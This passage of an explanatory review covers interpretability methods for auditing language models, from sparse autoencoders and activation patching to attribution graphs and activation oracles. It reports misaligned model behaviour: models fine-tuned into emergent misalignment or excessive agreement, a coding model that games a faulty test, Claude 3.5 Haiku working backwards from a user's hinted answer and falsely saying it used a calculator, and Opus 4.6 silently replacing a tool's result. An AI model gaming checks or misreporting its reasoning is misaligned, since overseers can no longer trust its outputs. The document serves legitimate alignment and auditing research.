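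They tried this on a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. The top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. They found the same using 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The researchers were surprised that the same feature ranked first for both models. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and unwanted endorsement by 40%. It responds most to emotionally charged political argument, and the words it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". An auditor looking for the cause of excessive agreement would probably have searched for a feature related to flattery instead.

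The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual level and its average. The method also requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain only failures that have already been found.

Vetter and colleagues repeated the original comparison on four open models. They compared each misaligned model with a twin that they had fine-tuned on good answers from the same field, so that changes due only to the subject would cancel out. Most of the 200 features that increased most had nothing obvious to do with alignment. The researchers used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, and steered with each:

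| Model | Candidates | Candidates that caused misalignment | Label of the strongest | Misaligned answers when steering with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | Prescriptive gender morality | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | Propagandistic praise | 25% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | Machiavellian strategist | 16% |

Fine-tuning had produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered each of three models with 50 features picked at random from the same top 200. On average, a random feature produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen ones. The labels were therefore informative, even though four out of five candidates had no effect. By contrast, how much a feature's activation increased did not predict its effect, which supports Dupre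 la Tour and Mossing's criticism of ranking by activation difference.

The features that best caused misalignment were not always the ones that best removed it. Subtracting the strongest feature for Qwen or Gemma 2 failed to repair the misaligned models across all three fields. Steering can show that a feature can produce a behaviour, but fine-tuning may have produced the same behaviour in another way. Some of the best repairs came from strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened. Adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misaligned answers in Gemma 2 from 27.5% to 1.25%.

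Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villainous characters, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents did not make the models coherently misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini generated from them produced misaligned answers up to about 10% of the time. One interpretation is that the model already has a harmful persona from pre-training, and that fine-tuning on questions and answers attaches it to the role of assistant, which fine-tuning on ordinary web text doesn't do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted the persona directions before training any misaligned model, which supports the idea that the persona is already there.

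### Reading the training from the first few words

In all of these studies, researchers knew what behaviour they were trying to explain. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked what an auditor could learn about a fine-tuned model without knowing anything about its training. Their method needs only the original model and the fine-tuned one, not an SAE.

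They ran both models on 10,000 random web texts and, for each of the first five tokens, averaged the difference between the two models' activations in the middle layer:

δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

They translated this vector into words with the logit lens and Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt that repeats words, so the model's next word names what the vector represents. They also added the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

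The vectors were very informative about the fine-tuning, although the web texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, and Patchscope's ten most likely tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Another model had been trained on false facts about baking. When the researchers added its vector and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the answer began "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

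Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They gave a GPT-5 agent the readings and let it question both versions of each model. Compared with agents that could only chat with the models, this agent did more than twice as well at identifying the broad purpose of the fine-tuning and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

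The researchers suspect that the constant difference comes from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can reduce its loss by representing cakes whatever the text. In line with this, removing the constant difference made the fine-tuned models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, though it sometimes made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Developers train their deployed models on broad mixtures of data, so a proxy goal acquired there might leave no such trace. Planted goals in narrowly fine-tuned model organisms may therefore be much easier to detect than goals that arise in ordinary training.

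### Doubts about sparse autoencoders

SAEs offer more detail than an average difference, but the detail is useful only if the features correspond to what the model computes with. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of SAEs on a practical task, recognising harmful user requests. They reasoned that a probe limited to a few interpretable features should be less likely than an ordinary probe to pick up accidental patterns, and so should work better on new kinds of prompt.

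They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked harmful. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both sets. A probe that used a single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

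A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, with every feature available, also did significantly worse on new prompts than one trained on h, so the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent. The results contributed to the team's decision to give SAE research a lower priority.

The features did help the researchers notice accidental patterns in their data, such as prompts in one class that ended in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could spot such patterns too. In that paper's own comparisons, SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve results. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the team says it was "initially tricked by promising results", which disappeared once it found a strong enough baseline.

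SAEs also leave out much of what a model computes. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) gives a rough extrapolation for the SAEs of that year: replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made it predict text only about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features the researchers had chosen. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features. A model may represent "satisfying the grader" even if an auditor finds no feature for it.

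Sam Marks, who had worked on an audit that used SAEs to look for a planted goal, objected that DeepMind's experiment tested something else. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not make probes with few features generalise better, because the best rule for classifying harmful requests may depend on many concepts. He also pointed out that a linear probe can be used as a classifier without being understood, so its success suggests that the task did not require interpretability, rather than that SAEs are a bad form of it. Neel Nanda of DeepMind replied that the large gap still counted against SAEs, and that his view rested on several failed applications as well as this one. He thought SAEs were most useful for generating hypotheses.

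Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in cases where no dataset can separate the intended behaviour from the alternative. In his example, a model could tell people either what it believes is correct or what they believe is correct, and a probe trained on people's own labels can't distinguish the two. With labelled features, a person could in principle see which one the model relies on and remove the unintended one. Separating an intended goal from its proxy is the same problem, but DeepMind's task did not have that structure. In an earlier experiment, Marks and colleagues had used features to stop a classifier from relying on gender when it predicted people's professions. Deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the argument still lacks a convincing demonstration.

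Researchers still use SAEs for investigations. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls them valuable for characterising safety-relevant behaviour, but notes that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. A team in Anthropic's fellowship programme tried averaging a model's activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the SAE. In one test, a model said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95, when the correct answer is 88. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the averaged one concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. A language model comparing the two chose the averaged features as the better description of a turn 77% of the time. The averaged features were worse for picking out a particular turn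 from ten (74% against 95%), because averaging loses specific words.

### The return to neurons

In 2026, several groups questioned whether researchers had needed a second network at all. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that explanations based on MLP neurons could be as sparse as those based on SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

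In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, Cammarata went further and argued that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to produce. In his account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs usually started with one job and gained related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations separately, and estimated that about 90% had one main job and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. By contrast, in a 2023 study of a small one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and concedes that the share with one main job depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards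 as a single job.

His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) made more systematic measurements on a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the model's neuron activations raised its loss by only 2.9%, so an auditor can concentrate on the strong ones. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, but the test was easy because the alternative passages were random text. The researchers also accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

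Shone and Dunlap's work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, published on 23 November 2026, explains part of the disagreement. Each neuron adds a fixed vector wⱼ to the residual stream, scaled by its activation zⱼ. Researchers had mostly labelled neurons by the texts that make zⱼ large. Shone and Dunlap instead interpreted what each neuron adds, by applying the Jacobian lens to wⱼ. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of the Gospel of John. It adds "John" in both cases, although its inputs alone make it look polysemantic. The existing automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention the name.

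In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing in most layers. Facts were still spread over many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. These findings don't contradict Bolukbasi's result, because a label based on inputs can still change with the dataset. Shone and Dunlap's approach avoids some of that problem by relying less on such labels.

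Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether individual neurons are useful for safety. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected the neurons without labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers, and they steered models about as well as trained methods did. Sparse autoencoders take more work to use, since someone has to train one for each model and layer.

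Using neurons also makes it simpler to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, because both versions have the same neurons, whereas an SAE trained on one version may not fit the other. Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in models with backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off), emergent misalignment, and preferences learned from seemingly unrelated data. They found that fine-tuning had largely reused functions the neurons already had, much as Wang and colleagues found with personas, and the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. But these were model organisms, and Minder and colleagues' results suggest that such models can be unusually easy to interpret.

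## Interventions and circuits that test what causes an answer

A network can encode information without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds a copy of the last number. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units are 3, 6 and 3, and the network outputs 6. Probes could read the sum of the first two numbers from the first unit and the last number from the third with perfect accuracy, which would suggest that the network adds 1 and 2 and then adds 3. But the output depends only on the second unit, so changing the first from 3 to 300 would leave the answer at 6.

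To show that a model follows the intended procedure, researchers have to change an internal quantity and check that the output changes as the procedure requires.

### Activation patching

Steering and deletion can push activations to values that the model would never compute itself. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by copying an activation from another run of the same model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The procedure has five steps:

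1. Choose a second prompt that differs only in the fact of interest, such as "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt (the clean run) and save its activations.
3. Run it on the Louvre prompt (the altered run) and record the scores for "Rome" and "Paris".
4. Run the Louvre prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one, for instance the residual stream at the landmark's last token in layer 10. The later layers then compute as usual.
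5. See how far the scores have moved towards those of the clean run.

With invented scores, the three runs might look like this:

| Run | Prompt | Replaced activation | "Rome" | "Paris" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Colosseum | None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Altered | Louvre | None | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Patched | Louvre | Layer 10, landmark | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The share of the difference that the patch restores is:

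(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_clean − D_altered) = (3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 75%

So most of the information that separates the two answers passes through that location. One patch reveals little about the rest of the model, so researchers normally repeat the experiment over many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts. They usually report the results as a line plot of the output against the layer of the patch, as described in *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts.

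The second prompt determines which parts of the model the experiment can find. Patching from the Louvre prompt locates the parts that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt locates the parts that process the language. Neither experiment can find a component that has the same activations on the original and second prompts, however important it is to the answer.

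In the coding example, the two prompts could be the April task with a correct test and the same task with the faulty one. If the model returns whatever the test expects, editing the test in the prompt is enough to reveal this. With patching, researchers can also find where the expected value enters the computation. They can also change one internal quantity, such as a representation that a grader will score the answer, without changing the text. No edit to the prompt could isolate that quantity as cleanly.

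Heimersheim and Nanda warn that copying activations in opposite directions can give very different results. Copying clean activations into the altered run shows which ones are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying altered activations into the clean run shows which ones are necessary to maintain it. Suppose the coding model returns 31 only if it has registered both that the test expects 31 and that the test counts towards its score. Restoring only one of these does not bring back the 31, so copying clean activations one at a time misses both, but damaging either one changes the answer. If the model could instead take the 31 from either the test or a comment in the code, damaging one source has no effect because the other is still there, so copying altered activations one at a time misses both.

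In real models, when researchers disable an attention head that does a particular job, other heads sometimes take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. The original head then looks less important than it is, though its effect is usually still detectable.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Patching one location at a time shows which parts of a network matter, but to check whether a model follows the intended procedure, an auditor needs to test the procedure as a whole. Geiger and colleagues write the procedure as a causal graph, whose variables are the intermediate results, and match each variable to a location in the network. If setting a variable always has the same effect as setting the matching location, the procedure is a "causal abstraction" of the network.

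Their test is the interchange intervention. Take the hypothesis that an adding network first computes x + y, stores it at location L, and then adds z. The researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at L with the one from (4, 5, 6). The algorithm predicts 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In general, for inputs a and a′ and a variable S, the hypothesis requires:

algorithm(a, with S taken from a′) = network(a, with L taken from a′)

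The three-unit network fails this test. When L is the first unit, the network outputs 6 instead of 12, even though a probe reads x + y from that unit without error.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT on a difficult form of natural language inference, a task on which BERT had earlier relied on word overlap. The dataset, MQNLI, contains sentences built from templates with several quantifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A known algorithm solves the task by working up a tree. It compares the matching words of the two sentences, combines the results into relations between phrases, and combines those into an answer. The researchers fine-tuned the smaller version of BERT on 500,000 examples, and it scored 88.5% on the hardest version of the test, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM, an older kind of network.

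In one example of a swap, the first item has the premise "every baker eats bread" and the hypothesis "every angry baker eats bread". The premise entails the hypothesis because "baker" is broader than "angry baker". The second item has the premise "some sad professor sells books" and the hypothesis "some professor sells books", so the narrower phrase is in the premise. If BERT stores the relation between the two phrases at some location, copying the activation there from the second item into the first should change BERT's answer for the first item from "entailment" to "neutral", because what is true of every angry baker need not be true of every baker.

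For each variable and each candidate location, the researchers took 1,000 items that the network had answered correctly and tried swaps on all one million ordered pairs. They did not expect perfect agreement, so they looked for the largest group of items within which every swap, in both directions, gave the answer that the algorithm predicted. At least one swap in the group had to change the answer. For almost every variable, they found a sizeable group in BERT and a much smaller one in the BiLSTM. The best match for the relation between the sentences' objects, for example, was in layer 4, at the token for the adjective in the premise. The researchers could detect this relation with probes at nearly every location they tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

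This is much better evidence about BERT's procedure than its accuracy was, but it is partial. The researchers picked the best location and the largest group, which both favour a positive result, and they tested each variable separately. The training data also included labels for the pairs of phrases, and without them BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. The training had therefore taught BERT the intermediate steps that the researchers then found. Outside the successful groups, the experiment does not show how BERT reached its correct answers. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), concludes that BERT represents the relations between phrases only partially, and proposes training it until the swaps work.

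A more fundamental objection is that a sufficiently flexible mapping between an algorithm's variables and parts of the network can make almost any algorithm fit. Later studies often learn this mapping. If an activation still identifies the whole input, a mapping could decode the input, run any algorithm on it, and select whichever activation makes the network give the right output. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. On training tasks where following the description and passing the tests give the same programs, some mapping would then fit the description-following algorithm regardless of what the coding model computed.

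Most studies allow only linear mappings, which rules out the trick but assumes that models encode their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known exception in a pretrained large language model, though small recurrent networks have used non-linear codes. Sutter and colleagues reply that nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be. This objection applies less to the original BERT experiment, because Geiger and colleagues copied whole activations instead of learning a mapping.

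For the coding model, an auditor could write down two algorithms, one that takes the number of days from the description and one that takes it from the test, and check which predicts the results of the swaps. This can give evidence for one goal over the other, but only if someone has thought of both.

### Cheaper estimates of the same effect

Exact patching needs a separate run for every location. GPT-3's residual stream alone has about 197,000 combinations of layer and token when the prompt is of maximum length. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient g of the output score F, much as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did for SAE features:

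exact effect = F(with a replaced by a′) − F(with a)

estimate = (a′ − a) · g

This takes one run on each prompt and one backward pass to compute the gradient.

The estimate can be wrong when the gradient changes between a and a′. For example, if a component is so active that small changes to it make no difference, the gradient is zero, even though removing the component might change the answer. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies two kinds of failure that make the method overlook important components, corrects for both, and gives a way to bound the chance that any important components are still missed.

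Relevance patching keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a steadier coefficient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, obtain it by treating certain parts of the model as constants when they trace the output backwards. One is the activation function in each neuron, which in many transformers multiplies its input x by a gate between 0 and 1. At x = −1, the gate is about 0.16 and the neuron's output is −0.16. Suppose the patch changes x to 0, which makes the output 0, a true change of +0.16. The gradient at −1 is about −0.08, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.08, which has the wrong sign. Relevance patching holds the gate at 0.16 and predicts +0.16. (It is exactly right here only because the new input is 0.)

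Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared two estimates, attribution patching and relevance patching, with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "After Mary and John went to the shop, Mary gave a book to", where the model has to name John. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, attribution patching's estimates had almost no correlation with the exact effects (0.006), while relevance patching's had a correlation of 0.956. Relevance patching did better across eight models, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. However, all the prompts came from one simple task.

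Two papers keep the plain gradient estimate and correct its worst errors. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) uses a reliability score to flag suspect estimates and corrects only those for curvature. In a test on GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. An auditor can therefore screen the whole model with little compute and run exact patches only where the gradient estimates are likely to be badly wrong.

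### Building an attribution graph

All of these methods measure how a component affects the output. Attribution graphs, which Anthropic introduced in March 2025, also estimate how components affect each other, so a researcher can follow a chain of steps without guessing the algorithm beforehand. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build one.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from features, whereas a transcoder predicts what an MLP will output from what goes into it, so its features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If fₖ is the list of feature strengths at layer k, the predicted MLP output at layer l is:

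ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ f₁ + W₂→ₗ f₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ fₗ

Training a transcoder, like training a sparse autoencoder, penalises both prediction errors and active features. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a "replacement model" that only roughly copies the original. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in half of the cases tested, which excluded easy ones. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add back the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as "error nodes" and fix the attention patterns to those of the original run. These corrections make the replacement's output exactly match the original's, so the match is not evidence that the two models work in the same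 way.

With the attention patterns and the rescaling fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The link from feature s to feature t is the strength of s multiplied by a fixed weight:

Aₛ→ₜ = fₛ × wₛ→ₜ

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 0.5 from a "state" feature and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 3, and the sixth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

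Even a short prompt can produce millions of links. A pruning step keeps the nodes and links that most influence the output. It typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour, though hundreds of nodes may remain. A researcher then labels the features and groups those with similar meanings.

The resulting graph is a hypothesis about the original model, and researchers test it by intervening on that model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Haiku completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had one path from "Dallas" to "Austin" through "Texas" and another that linked them directly. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from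 a prompt about Oakland made Haiku answer "Sacramento".

More systematic checks had mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72. The replacement model predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew considerably over further layers.

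One of the graphs shows something that resembles a small goal, though it lasts for only one line of a poem. Haiku had to write a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the new line, and it ended the line with "rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit", and when they injected "green", it ended in "green". The intervention worked only at the line break. An internal representation of an outcome was therefore shaping the words that led up to it. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

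### An answer worked out backwards

The most relevant case for checking a model's procedure is a maths problem in which the user supplied the answer. Haiku had to compute cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, but it has no calculator and can't work out such a cosine directly. The user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Haiku's written reasoning gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. The steps look like an ordinary calculation that happens to confirm the user's result, but the cosine is about 0.755 (in radians), and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the user's answer as incorrect.

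Lindsey and colleagues graphed the computation that led Haiku to write the 8 in 0.8. One path started from the "4" in the user's hint. Another started from the "5" in the problem and in Haiku's text about multiplying by 5. Both paths led to features for dividing by 5, and specifically for 4 / 5 = 0.8, which promoted the digit 8. Haiku had worked backward from the answer it was supposed to reach to get the intermediate value, but its text presented the steps in the opposite order.

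To test this, the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" or division by 5, which moved the response away from 0.8. Suppressing the feature for 4 / 5 made an answer beginning with 8 less likely. When the researchers changed the number in the hint, Haiku consistently produced reasoning that ended at the new number.

Haiku's written reasoning did match the graph on a problem it could solve, the square root of 0.64. The graph contained the same calculation as the text, with features for the square root of 64 leading to 8. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself but always computed the root as 8 and finished with the correct answer. In a third version, which used the hard cosine without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator. The graph showed no sign of any calculation, although the method could have missed something the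 model was doing.

The model is meant to compute the answer, but it could instead produce steps that agree with the user. When the user's answer is right, both procedures lead to the same final number, and the written reasoning may look the same too. A black-box test that changes the hint would have revealed Haiku's dependence on the user's answer without a graph. The graph also shows the mechanism, a division by 5 that appears nowhere in the text.

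Lindsey and colleagues call the case somewhat artificial, and they already had a good idea of what they would find, unlike an auditor looking for an unknown problem. The graph also doesn't show why Haiku used the hint. They suspect that features related to flattery or to following hints played a part, but attention patterns determine what the model attends to, and the method holds those patterns fixed. Haiku may have been trying to please the user, or may simply have learned that a number stated in a maths problem is usually worth using. The same question of motive arises in less artificial cases, such as when Opus 4.6 replaced a tool's wrong result without saying so.

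### How often it works, and what it costs

Lindsey and colleagues report that graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed. Error nodes are one reason for the failures. When a user hid a request for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore couldn't trace what led to the refusal.

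Fixed attention patterns caused other failures. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that it chose "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how it had recognised 1945 as the right year. Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. If a coding model hacks a test because something has suppressed the features that normally keep it from cheating, those features won't appear unless the researcher thinks to add them.

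Circuit analysis is slow. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding a circuit took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words, whereas a reasoning model may write thousands. Lindsey and colleagues say that an experienced researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one to two hours, but that interventions take additional time. They caution that the method would very probably miss important safety-relevant computation, so finding nothing wrong should only slightly reduce suspicion of a model.

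Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that lets others make graphs of open models, and several groups have reproduced many of the original findings. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath present graphs as a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments then test. The review counted more than 7,000 graphs on the public site Neuronpedia, but found that error nodes often still blocked the important paths.

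Circuit tracing may be possible without the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues had found that raw neurons gave clearly worse results, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons can be as sparse as SAE features, and used this to trace circuits directly through the model's own MLPs. This avoids having to train a replacement, and the risk that the replacement works differently from the original. However, more detail does not guarantee better predictions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested models with planted decision rules and found that relevance patching helped most, while circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

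Each graph also covers just one prompt and one output token. The joint review compares graphs to "execution traces", which can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general. A graph of the April task might likewise show how the 31 in the test leads to the 31 in the program, but not whether the model uses the same process in tasks where the tests are sound.

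## Models that describe activations in sentences

Attribution graphs take a long time to read, and the Jacobian lens's word lists leave out how the concepts are related. Researchers have therefore trained language models, called verbalizers, to describe activations in sentences. For the coding model, a verbalizer might write "expects the tests to check for 31, although April has 30 days". If true, this description would reveal far more about the model's aim than the words "test" and "April". But a verbalizer can also write plausible descriptions that are false.

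### Asking a question about an activation

An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, fine-tuned to answer questions about that model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended an earlier method that had trained such models for narrower purposes. The oracle's prompt names a layer, contains one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h at the matching placeholder:

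h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. The formula rescales v to the length of h, so activations from any layer have a suitable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target model has a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) with an instruction such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about how the model is behaving. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In the third, which makes up more than half of the examples, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it has received. Any text can provide the answers for this task, so examples are unlimited.

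The aim is to train an oracle on questions with known answers and have it generalise to questions whose answers are unknown. There is some evidence that this works. Oracles trained only on activations from the original models could recover information that later fine-tuning had added. In one test, the target models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

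### Why a question can prompt a guess

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often guess, because the training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trace part of the problem to the training questions. Many ask about details of a complicated prompt that the activations probably don't contain, so the oracle can score well only by guessing a likely answer. The wording of a question also makes guessing easier. If an auditor asks whether the coding model is thinking about a grader, the question suggests an answer, and the oracle is a capable language model that can fill in the details.

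*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports clear examples of guessing in oracles for Qwen models. When the researchers asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, its predictions included "10" and "12" for every problem, even one whose answer was −8369. In a better-controlled test, they gave the target model either a complete problem or a version with a fact missing, such as a question about a swimming pool's floor area that left out the length and width. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that fitted the model's response to either version. An oracle that detected the model's state should have answered differently for the two versions, but this one gave the same answer in 53 of 54 cases and never identified the missing fact.

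An oracle can also be right without detecting anything about the model's reasoning. Much of its training is predicting nearby text, so it may recover the text from the activations and answer from that. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), shows that activations contain enough information for a verbalizer to reconstruct the prompt, and that verbalizers often use their own knowledge instead of the target's. Jakkli and colleagues saw signs of this when they asked an oracle what Qwen was concealing about topics censored in China. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle, and the oracle sometimes revealed more when it received no activations.

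Other results suggest that oracles do detect something in the activations. When Jakkli and colleagues steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before a language model reading the output could. Bauer and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated the oracles, because those based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was only 50% accurate, but the scores it gave to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

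Asking the oracle the same question several times helps filter out guesses. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers and accepted one only if at least eight agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases produced an accepted answer. Agreement is less helpful when the oracle makes the same wrong guess every time, as it did with "10" and "12".

### Describing an activation without a question

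A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being given a question that could suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is ordinary text.

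An NLA consists of two models that both start as copies of the target. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector, with the activation h inserted in place of one token's embedding, and writes a description z of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor sees only z. It has the same layers as the target up to the one that h came from, followed by a learned linear map that produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training minimises the reconstruction loss:

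L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

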